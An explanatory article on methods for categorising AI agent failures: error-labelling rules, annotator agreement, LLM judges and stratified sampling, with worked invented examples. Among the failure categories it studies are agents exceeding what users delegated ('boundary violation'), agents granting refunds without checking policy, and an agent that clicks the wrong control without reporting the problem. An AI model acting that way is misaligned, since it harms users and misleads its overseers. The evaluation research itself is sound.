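# Categorising AI system failures with human annotators: sampling, labelling, agreement and cost

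## What failure categories are for, and where the method comes from

Failure categorisation means sorting the failed runs of an AI system into named kinds, each with a written definition, so that the people who build or assess the system can see what goes wrong and how often. It usually follows an evaluation, in which the system attempts a set of tasks and a program or a person marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Many of these systems are agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps and call tools such as a web browser or a command line. An evaluation of an agent can produce thousands of failed runs. Reading them all would take too long, so people read a sample, build categories from it, and extend the labels to the rest.

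Categorising failures is useful because a pass rate is a poor guide to repairs. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 580 scenarios in which an agent must use tools to handle email, calendars, customer orders and similar office work. Running in the same agent software, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 66.8 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.1. Their failures broke down as follows.

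| Type of failure (% of the model's failures) | Qwen3-Max | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required tool call | 39.6 | 55.4 |
| Kept repeating an unsuitable call | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| Chose the wrong tool | 14.6 | 13.1 |
| Gave invalid or missing parameters | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Called tools in the wrong order | 4.4 | 1.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B would benefit more from a check for skipped tools, and Qwen3-Max from a limit on repetition. Naik and colleagues interpret the pattern as a split between strong models, which omit calls, and weak models, which make wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit that interpretation well, because it ranks near the bottom of their list but has the failure profile they attribute to strong models.

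Better evidence that categories can point to the right repair comes from robotics. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight coding agents operate simulated robots. A program checked whether each attempt passed but not where it went wrong, so the researchers divided the tasks into stages and had other models label the stage at which each attempt failed. They then gave the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, extra help on the same tests to see which earlier failures it would now solve. Access to the exact state of every object raised its overall success rate from 28% to 45%. With that access, it solved 34% of 97 earlier failures at stages that needed only a loose result, such as an object somewhere inside a container, compared with 14% in a run without the access. It solved 21% of 91 failures at stages that needed a tight fit or an exact path, compared with 19% without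 the access and 36% with unlimited restarts. These results come from one agent with one attempt per test, and models wrote the labels. Still, the overall success rate alone would not have shown that the access helped much more with one kind of failure than the other.

Different systems sometimes fail in the same way, though, so some categories describe the task more than the agent. When any two of the three strongest agents failed the same robotics test, they failed at the same stage in 56% of cases on average, compared with 31% expected by chance.

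Developers can use measures that take less work than building categories by reading, but each can mislead. One is the reason a run stopped, which software logs automatically. *Reveree* (2026) covers agents that analyse compiled programs to recover a hidden string, a standard exercise in computer security. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 52.9% of the challenges and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.8%, but 45% of Haiku's failures ended at a cap on planning rounds, while 37% of Opus's ended in a tool error. Repairs matched to the stopping reason, which would differ for these two models, rescued only 10 to 15% of the failures they targeted when the researchers tried them in other models. These repairs were a larger budget for models that ran out and an instruction to persist for one that gave up, and many of the runs they failed to rescue ran into the next limit. On the harder of the two challenge sets, the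 problem began before the run stopped, as 76% of solved runs recognised the algorithm inside the program, compared with only 46% of unsolved runs.

The topic of a task is another poor substitute for failure categories. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label wrong answers on three question sets known for requiring hard reasoning. About 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. The tested models had miscalculated, miscounted or left out something the question asked for. Run length is also an unreliable substitute. Longer runs fail more often, but Mehtiyev and Assunção found in a study of 9,374 runs that this relation reverses after controlling for task difficulty (summarised in *Failure as a Process*, 2026).

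### Terms and a worked example

A trace is the full record of one run: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the final result. *AI Evals*, a guide for software teams by the engineer Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, uses the word in this sense. Many papers use "trajectory" instead. A failure case is a trace in which the system did not achieve what the task or the user required.

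A failure category is a named kind of failure with a written definition that other people can apply. Its prevalence is the share of failure cases that belong to it. The set of categories is called a taxonomy, and it often has levels. The taxonomy in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has three broad groups. Errors of approach make up 47% of the failures the researchers could classify, and divide into wrong strategies (30%) and giving up too early (17%). Errors of understanding make up 31%, and most of them are gaps in domain knowledge. Errors of execution make up the remaining 22%.

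Annotators, the people who assign the labels, work from a codebook, which defines each category and gives decision steps, examples and exclusions. The codebook in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents failed their users, has 12 categories. One, "boundary violation", covers an agent that reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated. Each category has criteria that distinguish it from similar ones, and annotators may rely only on what the incident reports show, without guessing at intentions. An LLM judge is a language model that labels traces in place of a person, with the codebook included in its prompt.

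In an invented pool of 5,000 failed agent runs, 4,000 come from coding tasks, 800 from web research and 200 from customer service. Each group is a stratum, a part of the pool that people can sample separately. The strata are uneven in size, as they tend to be in practice. Customer service makes up 4% of the pool, so a reader who picks traces at random will seldom see a customer service failure.

### The procedure from start to finish

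Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe the core of the method for product teams: gather traces, write open notes, group the notes, count, and repeat. They prefer a single domain expert whose judgement settles everything. Researchers who want others to be able to reuse the categories add a test of agreement, and a large pool calls for a way to label what nobody has read. With those additions the work on the 5,000 runs goes like this:

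1. Decide which runs count as failures, and which error in a run the label should describe when there are several.
2. Draw a sample of the failure cases, with a chosen number from each stratum.
3. Read each sampled trace and write a free-text note on what went wrong. Qualitative researchers call this open coding.
4. Group the notes into categories, a step known as axial coding, and write the codebook. Keep reading until further traces stop producing new categories or changing old ones, the point called saturation.
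5. Have two or more people label the same traces separately from the codebook, and measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance. A fixed rule, called adjudication, turns conflicting labels into one final gold label.
6. Extend the labels to the unread traces, usually with an LLM judge, after checking its labels against the gold labels.
7. Count the cases in each category and estimate its prevalence in the whole pool.

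Researchers rarely complete these steps in a single pass. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the researchers split some categories and merged others, and two team members recoded a subset of the incidents after each change. The definitions took more than sixteen rounds to settle.

### Where the method comes from

The reading and grouping come from sociology. In the 1960s Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss studied how hospital staff deal with dying patients, and in 1967 they described their method in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. Grounded theory builds its categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis and looking for cases that bear on it. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965), which later became a chapter of the book, gives two rules. When analysts assign an incident to a category, they compare it with the incidents already in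 that category. When ideas about the category start to compete with the coding, they stop coding to write a memo.

Glaser's example is a category called "social loss". Nurses spoke of a dying patient as a greater or smaller loss to family, occupation and society. By comparing their remarks, the analysts found that the nurses judged this mainly by age, and then stopped coding remarks that only repeated the pattern. They still coded a case that went against it, an 85-year-old woman whom the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality". Saturation originally meant the point at which further incidents add nothing to a category.

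Glaser did not expect two analysts working separately on the same material to reach the same result, and wanted to leave room for invention. Comparing two AI systems by their failure counts requires more consistency between annotators. Machine translation offered a stricter model. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that grew out of European research in the 2010s, an annotator marks the faulty part of a translation, picks an error type from a shared hierarchical list and assigns a severity. Mistranslations and omissions fall under accuracy, and grammatical mistakes under fluency. A formula converts the annotations into a score. Because the list exists before annotation starts, different people can apply it to different systems and compare the results.

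Machine learning contributed a way to use error counts to decide what to work on. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a team with a program that detects cats in photographs and several ideas for improving it: stop it mistaking dogs for cats, stop it mistaking lions for house cats, and make it better at blurry images. Ng advises filling in a spreadsheet, with comments, while looking through about 100 misclassified images, so that one pass tests all the ideas. The lesson *Carrying out error analysis* gives the arithmetic. If a system errs on a fraction *e* of its inputs, and a share *p* of those errors belongs to one category, fixing that category completely lowers the error rate to *e*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 10% and dogs causing half the errors, solving the dog problem could at best lower the rate to 5%. If dogs caused only 5% of the errors, the best result would be 9.5%,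 and the team should probably work on something else.

That ceiling assumes that a repair is possible and the repaired cases do not then fail for another reason. Wrong labels on single photographs nearly meet these assumptions. Agent failures often do not, because a run that gets past one obstacle can still fail later in the task. In *Reveree*, most of the failed runs the researchers tried to repair failed again, either at the same limit or at the next one.

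Work on agents has drawn most openly on the sociological strand. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present their software as an automated version of grounded theory. They cite MAST as a forerunner, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built by hand from traces of multi-agent systems. There is much less evidence that the procedure leads to better systems than its popularity suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a version of the procedure but concedes that the recommendation rests on no controlled result showing that it improved an agent.

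### Discovery and estimation

People read failures to discover what kinds exist and to estimate how common each kind is. Step 4 of the procedure is for discovery and step 7 is for estimation. Glaser thought both could not be done in one round of reading. In his method, the analyst codes data "only enough to generate, hence to suggest, theory", and he left testing to other methods that come later.

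His reasons also apply to counting. The first concerns which material the analyst reads. In the procedure Glaser and Strauss define in *Theoretical Sampling*, analysts choose the next group to study for its relevance to the emerging categories, with no plan fixed in advance. This is a sensible way to find new things, but it doesn't reliably show how frequent they are. Saturation distorts the record further, because an analyst who stops noting incidents once they teach nothing new will end up with a similar number of notes for a very common failure and a fairly rare one.

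Suppose the agent granted a refund without checking the policy in 60 of the 200 customer-service failures in the pool, and nowhere else. The prevalence is 60 out of 5,000, or 1.2%. A reader who draws 100 traces at random from the whole pool has about a 30% chance of missing the category entirely. A reader who takes 50 of the 100 traces from customer service to get more variety will see about 15 cases and can describe the problem well. But if that reader reports that 15% of failures are unchecked refunds, the figure is more than twelve times too high. If the reader had stopped taking notes after the fifth case, the figure would have been 5%, which is not a valid estimate of prevalence either.

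Starting with estimation does not avoid the difficulty, because counting failures requires categories, and borrowed categories may not fit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an annotation project whose early taxonomy left out the failures that dominated the project's traces, although public taxonomies already covered related failures.

The usual approach is to define the categories first and then label failures with them. For *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators open-coded agent failures until new traces showed no new phenomena. They then froze the definitions, labelled the remaining traces, and relabelled the earlier ones. Relabelling matters because early notes may reflect categories that no longer exist. It makes the labels consistent but doesn't change how the traces were chosen, so estimating a count for the whole pool still requires a sample whose relation to that pool is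 known.

Even an accurate count of failures applies only to the pool it came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the distribution of failures in a published study reflects that study's tasks, systems and permissions, and is not a base rate for coding agents in general. In the invented pool, unchecked refunds make up 1.2% of failures because the evaluation happened to produce twenty coding failures for every customer-service failure. For a company that runs only the customer-service agent, the same problem accounts for 30% of failures.

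## Deciding which runs count as failures and which error to label

Some runs fail because the test is broken. Annotators who do not remove these runs will invent agent faults to explain them.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, audited hard tasks for such faults. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. A model then checked whether each task's test matched its instructions and whether its difficulty was genuine, which left 307 tasks. Fourteen human reviewers applied the same criteria to these and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Because the model had already screened for the same faults, the share of broken tasks among all hard tasks may be higher.

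In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, the test requires identifiers and log formats that aren't in the instructions, so a correct solution fails. In four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark set in a simulated environment, the test depends on events that never occur, so every run times out. The GAIA2 fault was in the adapter, the code that connects the benchmark to the team's own testing software, so the original benchmark may be sound.

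Broken tasks make up a larger share of failures than of the benchmark, because every run on them fails. If a share *b* of tasks is broken and the agent fails a share *f* of its runs on the others, broken tasks produce *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*) of all failures. With 5% of tasks broken and a failure rate of 20% on the rest, they account for 21% of failures. If the failure rate on the rest drops to 5%, they account for 51%. Checking for broken tasks therefore matters more as agents improve. Tasks that every system fails are a sensible place to start, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rerunning the same solution with only the test software or the environment changed, to see whether it still fails. The worked example assumes that none of its 5,000 failures comes from a broken task.

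Blocked websites and dropped connections are harder to classify because the task is sound but the agent may not be to blame. *AgentRx* includes them in its taxonomy. Among 44 failures of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents, 15 were misread tool outputs (34%) and 10 were access blocks, safety blocks or connection faults. Excluding those 10 would raise the share of misread outputs to 44%. Either choice is defensible, but the codebook has to state which one was made. Such checks cannot recover failures that never entered the pool, such as those that users never signal.

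### Four rules for choosing the error

Most long failed traces contain several errors, and researchers have used at least four rules for deciding which of them to label.

The most inclusive rule is to label every error. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) did this for 148 traces from research and coding tasks and recorded 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also labelled every repetition of an error.

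Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure they see, because early errors cause later ones, and to tag other independent failures if they have time.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, label the decisive error in a failed run. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems. An error is decisive if replacing the action at that step with a correct one would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, they label the earliest.

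*AgentRx* labels the critical failure, the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover.

An invented trace from the web research stratum shows how much these rules differ. In it, the agent must report a company's 2025 revenue, confirm it in a second source and keep its notes in a set format.

1. The agent writes its first note in the wrong format. Nothing later depends on the note.
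2. It opens the company's website and overlooks the link to the annual report, which gives the 2025 figure on its first page.
3. It searches the news instead and finds an article with the revenue for both 2024 and 2025.
4. It writes a second note in the wrong format.
5. It copies the 2024 figure from the article.
6. It submits that figure without consulting a second source, and the test marks the answer wrong.

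| Category | Every error | First error | Decisive error | Critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong note format | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlooked link | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misread source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Skipped check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first error is a harmless formatting slip. The decisive error is the overlooked link, provided the agent would have read the annual report correctly. The critical failure is the misread article, because the agent recovered from missing the link by finding the figure elsewhere. If many traces followed this pattern, the choice of rule would determine whether a team fixed the agent's note format, navigation or reading.

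If a system makes a mistake and then fails to check it against a second source, the skipped check gets a label only if annotators mark every error, even though the check would probably have exposed the mistake. Rules that favour early errors will tend to undercount missing checks, because these come late in a run.

Small differences in wording also affect which error gets labelled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling the first upstream failure that materially changed the agent's path to success, which would exclude the formatting slip. The Who&When definition ends more loosely, allowing the actions after the corrected step to change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would let an annotator repair steps 5 and 6 as well, so even correcting the note format would count as rescuing the run. The table uses a narrower reading, in which later steps change only because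 of the correction.

Two labels made under different rules can disagree without either being wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares the decisive steps in 88 Who&When runs with "origin" steps, where the run first went wrong in a way that led to the failure. It counts an origin at or before the decisive step as consistent with that step, and only a later origin as a real disagreement.

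### Marking all failures, then the critical one

In the first phase, the *AgentRx* annotators marked every failure in a trace, including those the agent later overcame. A failure was any point at which the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. For each one, they recorded the step number, a short description close to the wording of the trace, and a reason. In the second phase, they picked out the critical failure, and its category became the category of the whole trace.

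Listing every failure takes more reading than noting the first error, but it lets a team recount its failures under some other rules without returning to the traces. The choice of rule matters most for long runs. The annotators found 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One traces, or 6.7 per trace. In 39 traces from a retail customer-service benchmark they found 52, or 1.3 per trace, so the first failure and the critical one will usually be the same there. One Magentic-One trace had 22 failures. In at least nine of them, the browsing agent did not find information for the right date, and in at least eight, the orchestrator planned to ask someone by email, which was unlikely to work. Counting every error would give this run as much weight as about 17 average retail runs.

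The second phase can also overturn another team's label. In one run, Who&When puts the failure at step 3, where the browsing agent could not access the documents it needed. The *AgentRx* annotators noted that the orchestrator then gave the job to a file-reading agent, and they placed the critical failure at step 33, where that agent tried to open a file at a nonexistent path. This changed the diagnosis from a web access problem to invented information.

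*AgentRx* presents this as a mistake in Who&When, but the earlier label could be right under its own definition. If the documents had opened at step 3, the run might never have reached step 33. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined what appears to be the same run and disagreed with both labels. They saw no obvious error at step 3. Around steps 30 to 32, they could not blame any one agent, because the orchestrator had asked for a paper that, on their reading, had not been downloaded. The *AgentRx* annotators thought the file was in another location. The run then continued with a second plan until a content filter stopped it at step 66, so it is a matter of judgement whether the run could have recovered after step 33.

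### How far to trust a decisive-error label

Three experts divided the Who&When runs among themselves and labelled each one with the agent and step responsible for the failure, along with a reason. They marked 15 to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until they agreed. Each expert then checked another's labels against the shared standard.

But the annotators' written instructions did not match the formal definition. Annotators had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then the first step at which that agent made a mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. An annotator who followed these instructions could label an agent's harmless early mistake instead of the later one that ruined the run. The definition also describes correcting the step and rerunning the system, which the annotators did not do.

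Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs, all Magentic-One attempts at questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They considered the label doubtful in 14. The reasons overlap:

- In nine runs the system made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error. In one, it scrolled through an archive, then tried a calendar, then tried to guess the pattern of the web addresses.
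- In seven runs they found no clear error at the labelled step.
- In five runs two agents shared the blame. In one of these, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

Doubtful labels also distort tests of automatic labelling. GPT-5 picked the same step as the human label in 53% of the 15 runs with firm labels and in 7% of the 14 with doubtful labels. Even among the 15 firm labels, five marked an error caused by a content filter rather than a mistake by an agent.

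The figure of 14 in 29 comes from one team's second reading of long traces, some with more than 100 steps, and that team was arguing for a different method. Most Who&When traces have ten steps or fewer, which leaves less room for dispute. But three experienced annotators had similar difficulty with a similar task for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Before discussing their labels, they scored 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed on every trace. That is weak evidence that their labels are correct, since the Who&When labels were also reached by consensus.

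### One label per trace or several

Under a single-label scheme, each trace counts once and the percentages add up to 100. Under a multi-label scheme, a trace counts in every category that applies. Suppose that 60 of 100 traces contain a misread source, 70 contain a skipped check, and 30 contain both. If the misreading comes first in those 30 and the single-label rule is to label the earlier error, they count only as misread sources under the single-label scheme.

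| Scheme | Misread source | Skipped check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, % of traces | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Several labels, % of traces | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Several labels, % of labels | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Misreading is the larger problem under the single-label scheme but the smaller one under the other scheme. The single-label figures also don't show that eliminating misreading might fix only 30 of the 60 traces, because the other 30 contain a skipped check too.

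Percentages of labels are the easiest to misread, because long runs and repeated mistakes count for more. In TRAIL, 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or disobeyed instructions. This does not mean that 42% of the runs failed for those reasons, and the annotators rated about 44% of these errors as low in impact. Deshpande and colleagues had also given their coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors.

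*AgentRx* allows one category at the critical step, while Shi and colleagues assess each failed run against 12 failure modes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a compromise, with one primary label for counting and any number of descriptive tags. This suits a large pool because the primary labels sum to the total and the tags record problems such as the skipped check. Under any of these schemes, percentages should be reported with their denominators.

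### Symptoms, causes and what a trace cannot establish

A symptom is a visible problem that an earlier error produced. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that annotators often call errors. An anomaly is an irregularity that doesn't affect the result, such as the badly formatted notes in the invented trace. An error is a departure that contributes to a bad result, such as copying the wrong year. A failure is the bad result itself. The paper also distinguishes root errors from errors that spread from them or make them worse.

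It is easy to label a symptom instead of its cause because symptoms are often easier to see. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as though a PDF had downloaded when it had not, but the automatic judge in *AgentRx* attributed the failure to a safety block at step 51, near the end of the run. Similarly, the component that reports a problem may not have caused it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a planner that chooses an obsolete interface, a coding agent that implements it as planned, and a checker that reports the fault. The error began with the planner, or earlier if the planner relied on outdated documentation.

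Careful reading can trace such a chain but cannot prove that it is causal. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label based on a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. It also notes that verification failures were frequent even in the successful runs studied for MAST, the hand-built taxonomy of multi-agent failures. Reading some successful runs is therefore a useful check, because an error that is as common in them as in failed runs is a poor candidate for a cause. Transcripts are also incomplete. If an agent sends a payment instruction twice, the messages usually do not show whether the payment went through twice.

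Testing a suspected cause requires rerunning the system. Ma and colleagues edit the suspected step, keep everything before it and let the system continue. Their edits turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one set of web tasks and 28% on another, and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of their hypotheses about the cause. Sometimes different edits could each fix the same run, which meant it had no single decisive error. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which also scores diagnoses by rerunning, notes that a fix can work without addressing the earliest cause.

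A rerun can also succeed by luck. The strongest robotics agent, for example, solved some tasks it had failed earlier on a second attempt without extra help. A fair test therefore compares reruns with the correction to reruns without it.

Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset built by inserting an error into each of thousands of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives much stronger evidence that the labelled error caused the failure. But the dataset's makers chose which errors to insert, so it cannot show how often each kind occurs naturally.

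Few teams can rerun thousands of failures, but they do not need to if they are counting categories that describe behaviour. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a practitioner's guide, advises recording what the agent did, not why. When several causes remain plausible, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling the trace "unresolved" and noting the missing observation that would have settled the cause. In the invented trace, annotators can verify that the agent copied the figure for the wrong year, but not that it confused the two years, since it may have seen only part of the article.

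## Choosing a sample: strata, allocation and weighting

In a simple random sample, every trace has the same chance of selection, so the sample roughly matches the proportions of the pool. Customer service makes up 4% of the invented pool, so annotators who read a random sample of 200 traces will see about 160 coding traces and only about 8 customer-service failures, usually between 3 and 13. Eight traces may be enough to reveal a common problem, but they are too few to estimate precisely how common it is. If four of the eight show the same problem, it could plausibly account for anywhere from 16% to 84% of customer-service failures in the pool.

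In stratified sampling, the team divides the pool of traces into strata so that each trace belongs to exactly one. It decides in advance how many traces to read from each stratum, then draws that many from it at random.

### Which strata to use

The usual strata are the benchmark, the model, the harness (the software that lets a model call tools and work in steps), the type of task and the length of the trace. A feature is worth using if failures differ between its groups, or if someone will want separate figures for those groups. Whether a feature helps can depend on the category of failure. In labels that Shi and colleagues obtained from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 ran into a fault in its environment, such as a blocked network or a missing package, in 9.3% of its runs on hard tasks under one harness and 3.5% under another. It gave wrong factual answers in about 27% of runs under both. Stratifying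 by harness would therefore help to measure the rate of environment faults but would do little to improve the measurement of wrong answers.

Trace length is easy to compute, but a study of 9,374 runs summarised in *Failure as a Process* suggests that it partly reflects task difficulty. Stratifying by length still gives a valid sample, but a difference between long and short traces may come from the tasks.

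*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a sample that varies by task type, outcome, model version, area of the code, duration and tool use. This is good advice for variety, but crossing all the features soon produces more cells than traces. Four models, two harnesses, three task types and three length bands make 72 cells, or fewer than three traces per cell on average in a sample of 200. Customer service, one of the task types, has 24 of those cells, so if it gets 8 traces, at least 16 of its cells will be empty.

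One trace per cell is also not enough. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, notes that an unbiased estimate of the sampling error requires at least two units from every stratum, because a single unit doesn't show how much the stratum varies. Two traces from each of 72 cells would take 144 of the 200.

Shi and colleagues faced the same limit when they stratified 182 failed runs by benchmark, model and harness. Six pairings of model and harness and up to 54 benchmarks allowed for up to 324 cells. One of their categories, code changes made where they could have no effect, appeared only twice in the sample, too rarely to check an automatic judge on it.

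Two studies of sampling for AI evaluation found that finer strata can make estimates worse. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) divided each of four task groups into ten bands by an automatic judge's score. With a budget of 100 human labels, this left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and using five bands per group gave a smaller error. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried between two and eight strata on a set of exam questions and got the best results with five.

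Stratifying by one or two features is therefore enough for most samples of a few hundred traces. The team can spread the sample across other features by sorting. If it sorts the 4,000 coding failures by model and takes every 25th from a random starting point, each model gets close to its proportional share of the 160 places without a quota for every cell.

### Weighting the strata back together

Let *W*ₕ be the share of the pool that belongs to stratum *h*, and *p*ₕ the share of the traces read in that stratum that fall into the category of interest. The estimate of prevalence in the whole pool is

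*p* = Σ *W*ₕ *p*ₕ

where the sum runs over all strata. If the team reads *n*ₕ traces from each stratum, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure. The formula slightly overstates the error, because it ignores the fact that nobody draws the same trace twice. Multiplying each stratum's term by the fraction of the stratum left unread corrects this. The correction is small unless the team reads a large part of a stratum.

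Suppose a category, such as a skipped check, makes up 10% of the coding failures, 30% of the web research failures and 50% of the customer-service failures. Its true prevalence is 0.80 × 10% + 0.16 × 30% + 0.04 × 50%, or 14.8%.

Suppose that annotators read 67 coding traces, 67 web research traces and 66 customer-service traces, and find the category in 7, 20 and 33 of them. A team that forgets the weights will report a prevalence of 30% (60 of 200 traces), but the weighted estimate is 15.1%. The weights are needed because each coding trace in the sample represents about 60 traces in the pool, while each customer-service trace represents about 3. Reading more traces in the same equal proportions would make the unweighted estimate more precise, but it would still be around 30%.

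*PrefixGuard* (2026), which presents a method for warning of agent failures during a run, includes a review of 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks. The pool contained 2,318 failures from TerminalBench, 794 from SkillsBench, 469 from WebArena and 365 from τ²-Bench. The review gives totals only for the sample, but a reader could easily mistake them for prevalences in the pool. Weighting each benchmark by its number of failures changes the three most common labels considerably.

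| Label (a run can have several) | Share of the 500 runs | Weighted to the pool of 3,946 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with a known problem unresolved | 32.0% | 21.4% |
| Repeated an unsuccessful repair | 23.8% | 17.3% |
| Fixed one problem but left another | 22.6% | 13.2% |

The drop comes mostly from τ²-Bench, where all three labels were very common. It supplied a quarter of the sample but only 9% of the pool.

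### Dividing 200 traces between the strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the pool. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of traces. A third rule, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimises the variance of the overall estimate for a given sample size. It makes *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ*S*ₕ, where *S*ₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum. For a label that either applies or doesn't, *S*ₕ is the square root of *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ), which is largest when half the traces have the label. Large and mixed strata therefore get more traces, and a stratum where nearly every trace has the same answer gets few.

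The table applies these rules to the skipped check, along with a compromise of 120, 40 and 40 traces.

| Allocation | Coding | Web research | Customer service | Standard error, whole pool (points) | Standard error, customer service alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 160 | about 32 | about 8 | 2.5 | about 18 |
| Proportional | 160 | 32 | 8 | 2.4 | 18 |
| Equal | 67 | 67 | 66 | 3.1 | 6 |
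| Neyman | 144 | 44 | 12 | 2.4 | 14 |
| Compromise | 120 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 | 8 |

Stratifying makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise. Compared with a simple random sample, proportional allocation removes only the variance between strata, Σ *W*ₕ(*p*ₕ − *p*)² / *n*. That is about 8% of the total here, so 200 stratified traces are as good as 218 random ones. Neyman allocation raises this to 227. Equal allocation is worse than not stratifying. It takes two thirds of its traces from strata that hold a fifth of the failures, so its 200 traces are only as good as 133 random ones for the overall estimate.

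The compromise allocation gives the team better coverage of small groups. It matches the precision of the simple random sample on the whole pool, while the team reads five times as many customer-service traces. Little precision is lost because the coding stratum still has many traces after 40 are taken away, which raises the standard error for coding alone from 2.4 to 2.7 points.

A different category could reverse the ranking. Unchecked refunds, for example, occur only in customer service and have an overall prevalence of 1.2%. The standard error for that estimate is about 0.8 points with simple random sampling and 0.2 with equal allocation, and Neyman's rule would assign all 200 readings to customer service. Each category in a codebook has its own best allocation, but the team usually has to choose one sample before it knows the categories, which is another reason to compromise.

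The rule can also account for differences in reading time. If a trace in stratum *h* takes time *c*ₕ to read, *n*ₕ should be proportional to *W*ₕ*S*ₕ / √*c*ₕ. Suppose that coding and web research traces take 20 minutes each and customer-service traces take 5. The Neyman allocation in the table would take nearly 64 hours. In the same time, annotators following the adjusted rule would read 142 coding traces, 43 web research traces and 24 from customer service, twice as many customer-service traces as in the table.

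Neyman's rule rarely gives whole-number sample sizes, and Wright shows that rounding the results does not always produce the best allocation. Wright's alternative starts with two units in every stratum and adds one at a time to the stratum where it reduces the variance most.

### When the variances are guesses

The larger difficulty is that *S*ₕ depends on the prevalence the team is trying to estimate. For common categories, a bad guess does limited harm, because *S*ₕ only rises from 0.3 to 0.5 as prevalence goes from 10% to 50%. The more serious mistake is to assume that a stratum hardly varies and so read very few of its items.

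Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, with human labels for whether the evidence supported each answer. They grouped the answers by an automatic judge's score and used the judge's confidence to guess the variation in each group. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true figure) for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certain to be supported, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, although human annotators had found only 77% of those answers supported.

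Liu, Liu and colleagues had better results with guessed variances. They estimated a model's error rate on exam questions, which they grouped by how much a smaller model's repeated answers differed in meaning. Compared with simple random sampling, proportional allocation across these groups reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, and their approximate Neyman rule reduced it by about 16%. But they had kept the allocation fairly close to proportional by adding a large constant to every guessed standard deviation, so that no stratum could be sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Similarly, when Liu, Zou and colleagues made the judge less confident, the allocation usually moved towards proportional, and the error fell in 20 of 27 settings.

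Another option is to learn the variances from the first labels. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes an algorithm that updates its estimates after each observation and draws the next one from the stratum where it is likely to reduce the variance most. This complicates the statistics, because early results affect which traces people read later. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used pilot labels to set the allocation and then pooled them with the later labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A team with 200 traces to read can reasonably avoid this complication by starting from proportional allocation and raising the small strata to a useful minimum.

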